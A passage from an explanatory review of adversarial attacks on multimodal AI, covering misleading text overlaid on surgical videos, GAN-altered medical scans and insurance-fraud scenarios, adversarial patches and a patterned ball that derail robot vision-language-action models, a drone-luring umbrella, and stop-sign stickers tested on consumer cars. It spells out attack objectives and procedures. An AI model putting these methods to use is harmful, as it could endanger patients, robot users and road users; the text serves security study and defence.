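In clips with visible bleeding, the overlaid words "No bleeding detected" reduced Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 100% to 77%. In clips without bleeding, text falsely reporting it reduced Gemini's accuracy from 90% to 67% and Qwen's from 70% to 3%. o4-mini-high was right on 50% of the bleeding clips whether the text was conspicuous or disguised as information from the surgical equipment. Gemini was right on 93% with the disguised text, and in other tests it sometimes warned that the overlay did not match the video.

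Asking the models to assess the blood's colour, flow, source and quantity before answering had mixed results. Under attack, Qwen's accuracy on the bleeding clips rose from 42% to 67%, but o4-mini-high's fell from 50% to 37%. The false text also affected these intermediate steps, and models were more likely to misjudge the flow and amount of blood than its colour. The bleeding test had only ten clips of each kind, so small differences between models mean little, but the larger falls in accuracy are hard to explain by chance.

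### Rare anatomy without an attacker

An unaltered scan can also mislead a multimodal model. *6 Fingers, 1 Kidney* (Mayer, Kalinowski and colleagues, 2025) matches 100 images of rare anatomy with 100 images of typical anatomy. The rare cases include extra fingers, organs arranged as a mirror image of the normal layout, and horseshoe kidney, a condition affecting about 1 person in 500 in which the two kidneys are fused into one organ.

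The researchers asked 25 models simple questions about what was visible, such as how many kidneys or fingers there were. Average accuracy was 71% on the usual anatomy and 28% on the rare cases. GPT-5 did best on the rare cases with 44%, compared with 80% on the usual ones. Three medical students averaged 83% and 91%.

Most of the wrong answers described typical human anatomy. When the image showed a single fused kidney, the models answered "two" in 96% of cases. Within one family of models, a version with about a hundred times as many parameters as the smallest was only slightly more accurate on rare cases (25.9% versus 25.0%). More reasoning changed the results of three leading models by at most four percentage points. Telling the models that the anatomy might be unusual raised most models' scores by 4 to 14 points, but they still did much worse than on the usual images. When the models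 could answer "unsure", they did so for only 2.5% of the rare cases.

Mayer and colleagues call these images "natural adversarial" examples, a term from earlier work on everyday photos. But nobody designed them to cause errors, and a check for tampering would find nothing wrong with a real scan of a horseshoe kidney. A hospital has to test the model on such images to find out how often it misreads them, as it does with scans from an unfamiliar machine.

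## Who would alter a scan, and would a clinician notice?

Few people who handle medical images have a reason to harm a patient, but many stand to gain or lose money depending on what an image shows. Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues made this argument in *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning* (Science, 2019). US insurers process billions of medical claims a year. Doctors and hospitals earn more when a claim is approved, while insurers save money by refusing it.

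Some providers already adapt their records to the software that checks claims. A common fraud is upcoding, or billing for a more expensive service than the patient received. Other adjustments are harder to condemn because every code on the claim is true. For example, the Endocrine Society's website advised doctors treating patients with obesity to bill for the component diseases of metabolic syndrome, such as high blood pressure, instead of the syndrome itself, because insurers were likely to reject a claim that combined the syndrome with obesity.

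Finlayson and colleagues expected the same incentives to affect images once insurers demanded them as proof and used models to check them. At the time, they knew of no sophisticated adversarial attack in health care.

### Who could gain, and how

Their earlier technical paper, which reported the tests on three medical classifiers, also described several hypothetical frauds. In one, an insurer pays to remove a mole only if a model classifies a photo of it as needing surgery. A dishonest dermatologist makes tiny changes to the photos so that the model always gives that result. The dermatologist has easy access to the photos because they take them and send the files. Finlayson and colleagues point out that the dermatologist can also choose borderline moles, on which specialists disagree, so a human auditor would find nothing clearly wrong.

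The fraud works only if the insurer lets the model settle the claim. The dermatologist probably wouldn't have access to that model. They would have to design the altered image to fool a different model and rely on it fooling the insurer's too, or learn from rejected claims, which leave a record.

In another scenario, an insurer must pay for eye surgery whenever an approved model detects diabetic retinopathy, so it alters mildly positive images to make the model find no disease. This scenario is less convincing, because the clinic still has the original image and can run the model again. An insurer can also save money without altering images, for example by disputing more claims.

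A drug company might alter the scans taken after treatment in a clinical trial so that a model measures smaller tumours. The reward could be large, as Finlayson and colleagues cite an estimate that the median cancer drug had earned $1.67 billion four years after approval. The company could publish the altered scans without anyone seeing a difference. But in a blinded trial, the people handling the scans should not know who received the drug, and altering everyone's scans would make the tumours measure smaller in both groups. A radiologist who measured the tumours by hand would also get a different result. The fraud would therefore work only if someone broke the blinding and the regulator relied on the model alone.

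Sabotage is possible too. In *CT-GAN*, Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019) imagined attackers who give a political candidate a false cancer diagnosis, or who alter a few scans and demand payment to reveal which ones. An outsider first needs access to the images, and the researchers demonstrated one way to get it, with a hospital's permission. They entered the radiology department at night after cleaners had opened the doors, and took 30 seconds to connect a small computer between a CT scanner and the hospital network. The scanner then sent a scan of a medical dummy without effective encryption, and the computer intercepted it.

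### Simpler frauds

A cheat who wants a picture of a diseased retina or mole can simply submit one from another patient. Finlayson and colleagues argue that insurers could catch this, because retinas, X-rays and skin photos are often as distinctive as fingerprints. Software could compare each image with the patient's earlier ones, or search past claims for a match under another name. A tiny adversarial change to the patient's own image would leave the distinctive features intact and pass both checks, so such changes become worth the effort mainly after insurers have made swapping images difficult.

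A recent case in Wuxi suggests that simpler methods can still be profitable. Wang (2024), in *Wuxi hospital accused of rampant fraud*, reported that Chinese authorities suspected a private hospital of illegally using nearly 22.3 million yuan ($3.16 million) of insurance funds, about half of it obtained with fabricated records. Investigators said that staff persuaded insured people to pose as inpatients, and that an ultrasound technician copied suitable images from a database of real patients. The Nanjinger's *Wuxi Hospital Shut Down and 15 Investigated as Criminals in Insurance Fraud* mentions nearly identical CT images for several patients. China Daily reported that a radiologist at the hospital had found diagnoses with no scans to support them.

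A dentist in Wisconsin defrauded insurers with real X-rays. He broke patients' teeth with his drill, X-rayed the damage and sent the images to insurers as evidence that the patients needed crowns, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of Wisconsin, in *Federal Jury Finds Grafton Dentist Guilty of Healthcare Fraud and False Statements* (2022). The insurers assumed that the X-rays showed the teeth before treatment. He billed more than $4.2 million for crowns between 2016 and 2019, and the same office later announced a 54-month sentence.

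Payers are starting to become interested in automated image checks. In 2026, China's National Healthcare Security Administration co-hosted a national contest for AI that reads medical insurance images. The organising committee's invitation to universities, *参赛邀请函* (2026), includes recognising genuine images among the abilities tested. If insurers adopt such tools, copied images will become less useful to fraudsters, and subtle changes to a patient's own image may become more attractive.

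### Altering the disease itself

Tiny adversarial changes don't visibly alter the anatomy in a scan, so a wrong answer from the model conflicts with the image. In *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021) therefore expected specialists to catch such attacks fairly easily. They instead tested alterations that add or remove visible signs of cancer, which can deceive people as well as models.

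The team used generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network produces fake images, another learns to tell them from real ones, and both improve as they are trained against each other. The researchers trained their GANs and a diagnostic model on mammograms from a collection of 4,346 images of 1,284 women. The diagnostic model had an AUROC of 0.82 on real test images.

Among the test images that the model had classified correctly, removing cancer changed its answer in 42 of 44 cases and adding cancer changed it in 209 of 319, an overall success rate of 69.1%. This rate shows how convincing the alterations were, but it is weak evidence of flaws in the model, because "no cancer" is a reasonable reading of an image that no longer contains any sign of cancer.

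Five breast-imaging radiologists then looked at 436 images, half of them altered, and judged whether each was real. Afterwards, they studied 100 pairs of real and altered images and judged 440 new images. The table shows the percentages of real and altered images they identified correctly.

| Reader's experience | Altered, before training | Altered, after training | Real, before training | Real, after training |
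|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 years | 29 | 30 | 94 | 85 |
| 13 years | 51 | 65 | 65 | 49 |
| 12 years | 35 | 51 | 100 | 97 |
| 7 years | 71 | 70 | 94 | 95 |
| Under 1 year | 44 | 27 | 61 | 65 |

Training clearly helped only the reader with 12 years' experience. The reader with 13 years' experience spotted more altered images afterwards but also rejected more real ones, and the least experienced reader became worse at spotting alterations.

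False alarms would matter much more in a hospital, where altered images are presumably rare. If one scan in 1,000 were altered, the reader who spotted 71% of the altered images and wrongly rejected 6% of the real ones would raise about 84 false alarms for every altered scan she caught. Before training, the reader with 12 years' experience raised no false alarms but missed most of the altered images.

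The readers did not have to make a diagnosis, and they saw the mammograms at reduced resolution. The test therefore doesn't show how often an altered mammogram would lead to the wrong treatment.

Mirsky and colleagues did ask for diagnoses. Their program cuts a small cube out of a CT scan of the lungs, blanks out its centre and uses a GAN to fill the gap to match the surrounding tissue. One GAN, trained on nodules 10 to 16 millimetres wide, adds similar ones. Another, trained on harmless nodules under 3 millimetres, replaces large nodules with tissue that looks healthy. The program then adds noise to hide the blur left by processing and pastes the cube back.

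Three radiologists with two to seven years' experience read 80 scans without knowing that some were altered. Thirty had nodules added, 30 had nodules removed and 20 were untouched. The radiologists reported cancer in 89 of 90 readings of scans with added nodules, and found none in 81 of 90 readings of scans with nodules removed. On the untouched scans, they found cancer in 29 of the 30 readings where it was present and raised no false alarms. They judged that about a third of the added cancers needed immediate surgery or a biopsy. A model that had won a $1 million lung cancer contest also reported cancer in all 30 scans with added nodules and missed it in 26 of the 30 with nodules removed.

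The researchers then told the radiologists about the attack and gave them 20 more scans. Added nodules still fooled them in 60% to 70% of cases, and removed nodules in 87% to 90%. These are ranges because the paper gives slightly different success rates in different places. The warning helped more against false cancers than against hidden ones, perhaps because a false nodule gives the radiologist something to examine.

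Crude copying was much easier to spot. When the team pasted nodules from other scans into ten healthy ones, one of the radiologists identified all ten as fake, but also judged three of ten genuine scans to be fake. The pasted nodules had mismatched noise and cut across nearby airways.

Newer image generators can produce an X-ray from scratch. *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, describes a test with 17 radiologists and 264 X-rays, half of them synthetic. Only 41% of the radiologists noticed AI-generated images before learning the purpose of the study. Once they knew, they distinguished real images from those made with ChatGPT with 75% accuracy on average, and their accuracy did not vary with experience.

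A second opinion may help. In *Eyes Tell the Truth* (2025), radiologists working alone recognised 74% of synthetic X-rays and 86% of real ones, but their combined vote was 96.7% accurate. A hospital could also compare a suspicious image with the patient's earlier scans, which the radiologists in these tests did not have. This would help most when the whole image is synthetic, because an altered scan still shows the patient's own body.

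### Does a clinician catch the model's mistakes?

A clinician can still see the disease in a scan with tiny adversarial changes, but may trust the model over their own reading. Psychologists call this automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

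Wrong suggestions reduced the share of mammograms that inexperienced readers rated correctly from 79.7% to 19.8%. For very experienced readers, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. Readers rated each mammogram on a standard scale of suspicion, so a wrong rating does not always mean a missed cancer, and they were not treating real patients. Still, it is hard to describe a clinician as an independent check on a model when wrong suggestions can change so many readings.

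Other experiments found smaller effects. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* recorded people's interpretations of X-ray examinations before and after they saw AI feedback. Wrong feedback reduced accuracy by 4.8 percentage points overall and 9.6 points among students, while correct feedback raised overall accuracy by 13.4 points. The harm may have been smaller because the participants had already made their own judgement, but the studies differ in too many other ways to be sure.

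A clinician who recognises the disease correctly may still act on a wrong AI output. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, trainee doctors read breast images with misleading AI risk estimates. In 19.4% of the cases they had categorised correctly, they changed the recommended care to match the wrong estimate. Warning clinicians may not prevent this. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for ultrasound specialists, cites evidence that clinicians followed wrong advice on chest X-rays even when they knew the system was unreliable.

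None of these experiments used adversarial images. An attacker could mislead clinicians more often than randomly placed errors would by choosing borderline cases, in which a clinician has less reason to overrule the model. A clinician is most likely to protect the patient by reading the scan before seeing the model's answer and checking it against other evidence. This offers less protection if the attacker has changed the anatomy shown in the scan. A biopsy may reveal that an added tumour isn't there, but if an attacker erases a patient's tumour from the scan, the patient may never have a biopsy. If the treating clinician is committing the fraud, their review gives the insurer no protection.

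### Signing images at capture

A hospital can check whether an image file has changed without anyone having to spot the alteration. A program computes a short string of characters, called a hash, from the file, and changing even one pixel produces a different hash. Finlayson and colleagues proposed storing the hash when the scanner captures the image, then comparing it with the hash of the file the model receives. This would expose tiny adversarial changes as well as an added tumour.

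An attacker who can replace both the image and the stored hash can defeat this check. A digital signature is stronger because the scanner signs the hash with a secret key, and other computers use a matching public key to verify that the signature came from that scanner. If the signature also covers the patient's identity and the time of the scan, moving the image to another patient's record invalidates the signature.

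DICOM, the standard file format for medical scans, supports digital signatures. But Mirsky and colleagues had never seen a hospital archive use them, and RSNA's 2026 press release still recommended adding signatures when scans are captured. The software that displays the scan or runs the model also has to check the signature and reject files that fail. Routine changes such as compression also invalidate the signature, so the hospital has to keep the signed original and record every later version.

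Images from outside the hospital may have no signature. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (2026) identifies patient uploads, referrals and messages as routes for fake images. It advises clinicians to check the source and compare the image with the patient's history before acting on it.

A valid signature proves only that the file has not changed since the scanner signed it. An image that malware altered before signing would still have a valid signature, and so would the Wisconsin dentist's X-rays, which were genuine pictures of damage he had caused. Finlayson and colleagues describe an eye doctor who sticks an adversarial patch on the camera's lens so that the model classifies every retina as diseased. The camera would sign each photo with the patch already in it.

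They did not build such a patch. A pattern stuck on a lens would probably be badly out of focus, so the attacker would have to design it to work when blurred. Someone looking at the photos might also notice it. Inspecting the camera, or taking a test photo of a known target, could reveal a patch that a signature cannot detect.

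## Can a robot be made to act wrongly through its camera?

A classifier that misreads an image gives one wrong answer, but a robot keeps taking new images, and what it sees depends partly on what it has just done. If its gripper drifts to the left of a cup, the next image shows the mistake and the robot may correct it. But the gripper may also knock the cup over, leaving the robot to continue from a scene unlike any in its training.

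Suppose a robot receives 20 commands per second, and an attack shifts each one by 1 millimetre. If the shifts go left or right at random, the gripper will typically be about 6 millimetres off target after two seconds. If they all go the same way, it will be 40 millimetres off, unless the robot corrects itself. *Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems*, a review of 237 papers by Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri, warns that errors in perception pass straight into planning and control, often with little human oversight, and that these stages can amplify them.

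### The iCub test

In *Is Deep Learning Safe for Robot Vision?* (2017), Melis, Demontis and colleagues attacked the object recognition system of iCub, a humanoid research robot. The robot's software cuts the object out of the camera image, and a network pretrained on ImageNet turns the cut-out into 4,096 numbers. A simpler classifier uses these numbers to name the object, and a human teacher can correct its mistakes.

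The researchers had full access to both parts and used the robot's own photos of 28 everyday objects. As a control, they compared computed changes with random changes of the same size. The random changes moved the network's output by an average distance of 0.022, and the computed ones by 2.386, more than 100 times as far.

In one example, researchers made a robot's vision software mistake a bottle of detergent for a cup by altering only the pixels on the bottle's label, as a sticker might. They didn't print the sticker or let the robot act on the wrong answer, so the test showed a weakness in the robot's recognition but not what the robot would do.

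### How a VLA chooses a movement

A vision-language-action model turns a camera image and an instruction into a movement, with no separate step that names the object. In OpenVLA, a public model that several of the later studies attacked, a visual encoder divides the image into small squares and turns each into a list of numbers. The model also turns the words of the instruction into lists of numbers. A large language model then processes all the lists together and outputs seven values: three for the change in the gripper's position, three for its rotation, and one for opening or closing it. The robot moves, the camera takes another image, and the process repeats.

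OpenVLA chooses each position and rotation value from 256 evenly spaced options, much as a classifier chooses a label. Neighbouring options differ by only about 0.007, so an attack that shifts a value by one option has almost no effect on the robot. To have a real effect, an attack has to shift the value much further, and usually more than once.

Other models output several movements at a time. OpenVLA-OFT, a later version of OpenVLA, outputs eight. Pi0 and RDT start from random numbers and refine them step by step into a sequence of movements.

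Wang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, describe an attack that pushes each value in a robot's movement towards the extreme farthest from the correct value. If the correct value is 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, that extreme is 1. The model gives each of 256 options a probability, and the attack averages the options, weighted by probability, to get *s*. It then adjusts an adversarial patch to minimise (*s* − 1)². This average changes smoothly even while the model's top choice stays the same, so the attack always has a gradient to follow. Another version turns the direction of movement away from the correct one.

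Xu, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*, instead disrupt the match between the image and the instruction. If *p*ᵢ is the list of numbers for one square of the image, *p*ᵢ′ is the same list after the patch is added, and *w*ⱼ is the list for one word, their attack increases the average over all squares and words of

|cos(*p*ᵢ, *w*ⱼ) − cos(*p*ᵢ′, *w*ⱼ)|

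Here cos is the cosine similarity used in face matching. If a square showing part of a bowl has a similarity of 0.6 to the word "bowl" and the patch lowers it to 0.1, that pair contributes 0.5. A second term makes the altered image's lists as different as possible from the original ones.

This attack requires the weights of the model's encoders, but not the weights of the language model or any knowledge of the robot arm. It is "model-agnostic" in that the same method can be applied to different models, but the attacker still needs the encoder weights of each one.

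### Patches in view of a robot arm

Both groups tested their attacks on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark with four sets of ten tasks, such as putting a carton of orange juice in a basket. The tasks in one set, LIBERO-Long, are longer and have several steps.

Wang and colleagues had full access to OpenVLA and placed the patch where it covered neither the robot nor any objects. OpenVLA completed 76.5% of tasks without a patch and 71.7% with a patch of random noise. Under the strongest attack, OpenVLA failed all 2,000 attempts. The patch computed on one version of OpenVLA also worked on three versions trained for other groups of tasks.

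A standard attack that only lowered the model's confidence in the right action did almost as well, causing failure in more than 99% of attempts. The robot-specific attack had a clearer advantage when the researchers computed patches on footage of real robots and tested them in the simulator. On one group of tasks, it caused failure in about 99% to 100% of attempts, while the standard attack did so in 56% to 61%.

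Wang and colleagues also tested a printed patch on a real UR10e arm with a single fixed webcam. Over 100 attempts at grasping, placing and manipulating objects, they report an attack success rate of just over 43%. They give no results for the same tasks without a patch or with a harmless one, so it is unclear how many of the arm's failures the patch's pattern caused.

Xu and colleagues worked only in simulation, with patches covering about 5% of the image. OpenVLA completed an average of 75% of tasks across the four groups without a patch, 53% with random noise and none with the computed patch. In the same three conditions, OpenVLA-OFT completed 97%, 86% and 35%, and Pi0 completed 85%, 81% and 54%.

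OpenVLA-OFT and Pi0 also use a camera on the robot's wrist, and Xu and colleagues suggest that the extra view may make them more robust. However, the researchers pasted a separate patch into each camera's image. A printed patch would have to work from both cameras' views at once, which the researchers did not test.

Random noise reduced OpenVLA's success by 21 percentage points in this study but by only 5 in the earlier one. The patch's position may explain the difference, since Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their patch sometimes covered important objects.

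Both groups noticed that their computed patches looked like parts of a robot arm. Xu and colleagues suspect that the visual encoders rely too heavily on the arm's appearance because the arm fills much of nearly every training image. This would also fit Pi0's greater robustness, since its original training included wrist-camera images, but the models differ in other ways too.

In *When Alignment Fails*, Yan, Xie and colleagues (2025) present VLA-Fool, a set of attacks on the image, the instruction or both. They tested it in simulation on a version of OpenVLA trained for LIBERO, with five attempts per task. When the attacker had full access to the model, a patch made to look like a small object in the scene caused failure in about 75% of attempts, and a patch on the robot's arm caused failure in 100%.

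The results don't include a failure rate without an attack, though in Xu and colleagues' tests it was about 25% for OpenVLA. Ordinary image noise, which requires no knowledge of the model, was also effective. Black and white specks scattered over the whole image caused failure in 85% of attempts, more than the patch that looked like an object. The specks covered a much larger area, but the comparison shows that a high failure rate can reflect a fragile model as much as a clever attack.

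Altering the image and the instruction together caused failure in 96% to 100% of attempts, but an attacker who can only put something in front of the camera could not do this. An attacker who can rewrite the instruction may not need to alter the image, because adding random code to the end of the instruction caused failure in 82% of attempts.

### A patterned ball on the table

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities*, used a ball with a computed pattern on its surface instead of a flat patch. The ball was slightly smaller than a tennis ball, with a radius of 3 centimetres. They attacked the models Pi0 and RDT, which controlled a two-armed Aloha robot with one camera overhead and one on each wrist.

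The researchers did not use the model's weights. To estimate a gradient, they changed every value in the pattern up or down at random, ran the task, then ran it again with each change made in the opposite direction. The difference between the two results shows roughly whether the combined change helped. Testing the pattern's 49,152 values one at a time would take 98,304 runs for each estimate, while this method takes two. Its estimates are much noisier, but repeating the process many times still improves the pattern.

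Even so, the search used 500 steps for each combination of model and task and took about a week on one high-end graphics card. Running the search on someone else's robot would be impractical, so an attacker would probably need a copy of the model and a simulator.

The attack had three main goals. Making the robot fail tasks it would otherwise complete had the largest weight, 0.45. Moving the gripper away from its normal path had a weight of 0.30, with late deviations counting more because precision matters most near the end of a task. Making the arm change direction abruptly had a weight of 0.20. The remaining 0.05 was for keeping the pattern smooth and printable.

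The simulated test covered 13 tasks, chosen partly because the models did well on them. The easy setting had an uncluttered tabletop, while the hard setting added irrelevant objects and varied the lighting and materials. The ball appeared at random positions in view of at least two cameras. The results table shows the average success rate, calculated from the per-task results. The paper's own averages differ from these by up to 2.4 points.

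| Setting | Model | Without the ball | With the ball | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, easy | RDT | 59.5 | 27.2 | 32.3 |
| Simulated, easy | Pi0 | 76.7 | 36.8 | 39.9 |
| Simulated, hard | RDT | 33.2 | 2.0 | 31.2 |
| Simulated, hard | Pi0 | 35.7 | 1.8 | 33.8 |
| Real robot | RDT | 43.2 | 17.6 | 25.6 |
| Real robot | Pi0 | 60.2 | 28.4 | 31.8 |

The paper's headline figure, a reduction of 31.2% to 39.9%, is therefore in percentage points, which obscures a large difference between the two simulated settings. The ball eliminated a little over half of the models' successes in the easy setting and about 95% in the hard one.

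To test the attack on a real robot, the researchers printed the ball and used it in five of the tasks. They report a "transfer rate" of 81% to 82%, which is the share of the simulated drop that remained on the real robot. They calculated it against the easy setting, so the test doesn't confirm the almost complete failure seen in the hard one. They don't say how many attempts the real robot made.

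Yang and colleagues did not test a plain ball, which might also disrupt the model or get in the arm's way. In their tests, a ball of the same size with a pattern designed only to make the arm change direction reduced success by 8 to 12 points. A plain ball would probably reduce it by no more than that, so most of the drop with the full attack seems to come from the pattern.

The attack worked less well when fewer cameras could see the ball, and its success rate fell by 14 to 19 points when only one could. A larger ball, with a radius of 5 centimetres, was also less effective because it often extended beyond the edge of the camera image.

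### Choosing which object the robot mishandles

In these tests, the researchers had some access to the models they attacked or to closely related ones. In *One Patch, Many Policies*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested whether a patch would also work on quite different models. They computed the patch with full access to FastWAM, a world action model (a robot model that also learns to predict how the scene will change). They then used the same patch against four other models without querying them.

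The patch is a 25-centimetre square that lies on the table under an object the robot has to handle. The simulator draws it in perspective for each camera and hides any part that an object covers, so it resembles a real printed patch more closely than a square pasted into the image would. The results table shows the percentage of 400 LIBERO attempts that succeeded in each condition, using the better of two patches against FastWAM.

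| Model | No patch | Random patch | Computed patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| FastWAM | 95.5 | 62.3 | 32.5 |
| LaWAM | 99.0 | 92.3 | 36.8 |
| Cosmos Policy | 98.5 | 86.0 | 38.8 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.3 | 87.5 | 50.0 |
| Pi0 | 93.0 | 76.3 | 26.0 |

The random patch accounted for more than half of the drop on FastWAM, the only model the attacker had full access to. On the four unseen models, the random patch did much less damage, and the computed pattern caused most of the drop. The attacker still knew the tasks and each scene's layout, and all the models were tested on the same benchmark, so the results may not apply to a robot in an unfamiliar workplace.

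The patch had to be close to the right object. At three fixed positions elsewhere on the table, it left the robot's success rates between about 50% and 91%. The researchers used this to choose which object the robot would mishandle. In six tasks with two movable objects, they put the patch under the second one. The five models failed 293 of 300 attempts, after handling the first object correctly in 265 of them.

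Liu and colleagues report that printed patches also disrupted a real robot, but the main paper gives no success rates for that test.

### Does the robot recover?

An attacker may not be able to keep a patch in view for the whole task, because someone might remove it or the robot might turn away. In *Beyond Patch Removal*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured what happens once the patch is out of view. They ran OpenVLA-OFT in simulation and pasted patches, computed with Xu and colleagues' method, directly into both camera images.

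The success rate on LIBERO-Long fell from 91% to 9% when the patch was present throughout. With a random patch in the same place, it was 80%. The researchers then saved the exact state of the simulation at several points, starting when the patch first clearly affected the robot's movements. From each point, they removed the patch and let the same model continue for the remaining time.

The robot still completed 78% of the tasks when they removed the patch at the first of these points. It completed 71% when they left the patch in view for one more set of eight movements, and only 36% after two seconds. On another group of tasks, LIBERO-Goal, the rate fell from 97% to 39% over the same period. Without any attack, the robot completed every one of these attempts from the same points, so it had enough time to finish.

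Wu and colleagues tested whether the robot failed just because the patch's errors were large or kept pushing it the same way. They added errors of the same size directly to the robot's commands. After the same two seconds on LIBERO-Long, it recovered in 90% of attempts when the errors went in random directions and in 87% when they always went in one direction. With a random patch, it recovered in 96%.

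The robot can therefore correct many errors, including ones that add up steadily. The computed patch left it in positions that were harder to recover from, and the researchers could not identify why. The patch's errors depend on what the robot sees, which may let them disturb a grasp at a critical moment. An error fixed in advance would do that only by chance.

### Failing a task or making a chosen movement

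A failed task is not necessarily dangerous, because these studies count a robot that runs out of time as a failure, just like one that throws a glass. In Wu and colleagues' tests, every failure happened because the robot ran out of time, and no object left the workspace. On the long tasks, however, the attack increased the average time the robot spent touching the scene from 0.5 steps to 8.9.

Making the robot perform a particular harmful movement is harder, and the evidence for it is weaker. Wang and colleagues tried to force individual movement values to zero. When they computed the patch on simulated images, tasks failed in 68% to nearly 100% of attempts, depending on which value they attacked. These rates don't measure how often the arm made the movement the attacker intended. Plots of the arm's path show less movement along the attacked axis, but that is still far from making it strike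 a person or pour a liquid in the wrong place. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) describes a natural-looking patch intended to steer a VLA towards any action the attacker specifies whenever the patch is in view.

The evidence that an attacker can make a robot move in a chosen way is stronger for drones, because the movement is simpler. A drone that follows a person tries to keep a set distance, and may judge it by how large the person looks in the image. If a pattern makes the tracking software underestimate that size, the drone flies closer. *FlyTrap* (2025) describes an umbrella with a computed pattern that draws such drones close enough to capture them or make them crash. It reports flight tests on drones whose software was known to the researchers and on commercial models from DJI and HoverAir. The attacker may be the person being followed, who could be trying to stop a stalker or escape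 the police.

None of these experiments involved a surgical robot. The false text placed over surgical videos, described earlier, misled models that answered questions about an operation but did not control any instruments. When a surgeon steers the robot by hand, an attack on such a model can cause harm only if the surgeon acts on its answer.

The danger from a wrong command also depends on the systems between the model and the motors. A controller can limit the arm's speed, keep it inside a fixed area and stop it when a force sensor detects unexpected contact. These checks don't use the camera image, so a patch cannot fool them directly. They could prevent or soften a blow from an arm that swings off course.

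Limits on a robot's movements and force would do little against errors that stay within them, which can include picking up the wrong bottle, letting go of a glass too early or putting a hot pan near a child. Some jobs also need considerable force. One of Yang and colleagues' tasks is hitting a block with a hammer, and a force limit low enough to make that harmless would also stop the robot from doing it. The studies of robot arms mainly measured whether tasks succeeded and how far the arm strayed, so they don't show how many of the wrong movements such limits would have stopped.

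## Do attacks on driving systems work on cars people can buy?

Attacks on driving systems have had uneven results in tests in the laboratory, in simulators and on cars sold to the public. Methods that usually fooled sign classifiers in the laboratory have rarely worked on recent cars. But an ordinary picture of a stop sign, shown on a screen for half a second, made a Tesla stop in the road.

### The stop-sign stickers

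Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, stuck black and white shapes on a real stop sign so that a model classified it as a 45 mph speed limit sign. They built both models they attacked and had full access to them. One recognised 17 common types of US road sign and got 91% of its test images right. The other, trained on German signs with US stop signs replacing the German ones, got 95.7% right.

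Their method resembles expectation over transformation, but uses real photos of signs as well as simulated changes. It first lets the pattern cover the whole sign to find the areas where changes have the most effect. It then confines the pattern to those areas and shapes it like graffiti, which drivers are used to ignoring.

In the stationary tests, the researchers photographed the sign from 15 positions between 1.5 and 12 metres away. With abstract stickers, the first classifier gave the chosen wrong answer from all 15 positions and the second did so from 12. Stickers spelling "LOVE" and "HATE" worked on the first classifier from 10 positions, and all five failures were within about 3 metres of the sign.

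For the drive-by tests, the researchers mounted a smartphone on a car, drove towards the sign at up to 20 mph and classified every tenth frame of the video. The abstract stickers produced the label the researchers had chosen in 84.8% of these frames with the first classifier and 87.5% with the second.

The researchers cropped every image by hand, so the classifiers always received a neatly framed sign. With rougher, partly random crops, the rate at which the classifiers gave the attacker's chosen answer fell to 70% and 60%, but they were still wrong 90% and 100% of the time.

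### From a misread sign to a missed stop

No classifier controlled the car in these tests. A car's software first has to find the sign in a wide street scene, and Lu's and Athalye's groups disagreed about this step. Eykholt's team later extended their method to a detector, but a driving system has further stages that can correct a mistake or pass it on.

A tracker links detections from one frame to the next. It can ignore an object that appears in a single frame and keep one that briefly disappears, typically for up to three seconds. At 30 mph, a car travels about 40 metres in that time, so one clear view of a sign may be enough. A map can also record the locations of stop signs, though not temporary ones. The planner combines this information to choose a path and speed, and it may brake for crossing traffic even if the camera misses the sign.

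*Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites a 2023 study in which attacks could make more than 70% of detections fail and still have no effect on a complete system with tracking, planning and control.

### Thirty combinations on four cars

Much of the team behind that 2023 study then tested cars that people can buy. For *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) borrowed or rented four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years. They don't say which four, but they list five candidates: the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson. Two of the cars recognised stop signs and three recognised speed limit signs, including one that recognised both.

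The researchers reproduced three methods for hiding signs: Eykholt and colleagues' RP2 and the later SIB and FTE. They had no access to the cars' software, so they designed the stickers using two public detectors and relied on the attacks also working on the cars. Three methods, two detectors and five pairings of car and sign gave 30 combinations. They drove past each altered sign three times at 5 mph, on the roof of a car park on sunny afternoons, and counted an attack as successful if the dashboard failed to show the sign when it should have.

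Of the 30 combinations, 28 failed in all three runs, and the other two, both stop-sign attacks on the same car, succeeded in all three. The overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers' transfer tests on research models. Three runs are too few to distinguish an attack that always works from one that usually does, since an attack with a 70% chance of success would work three times in a row about a third of the time.

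Each earlier successful attack involved a single type of car. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that adversarial signs consistently fooled a commercial system in real driving. FTE's developers had also fooled one unnamed car, but FTE failed on all four cars in the new test.

Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least a third of the sign-recognition systems sold in the US in 2023. This estimate is generous because they counted all the cars sold by all five candidate brands. They tested one model from each of four brands, and a brand may use different systems in different models.

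### When a car remembers a sign

The researchers also found that some cars keep signs in memory for much longer than an ordinary tracker would. They showed a sign to a stationary car for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still responded as if the sign were there. These cars stored the sign's type and position until they had passed its location.

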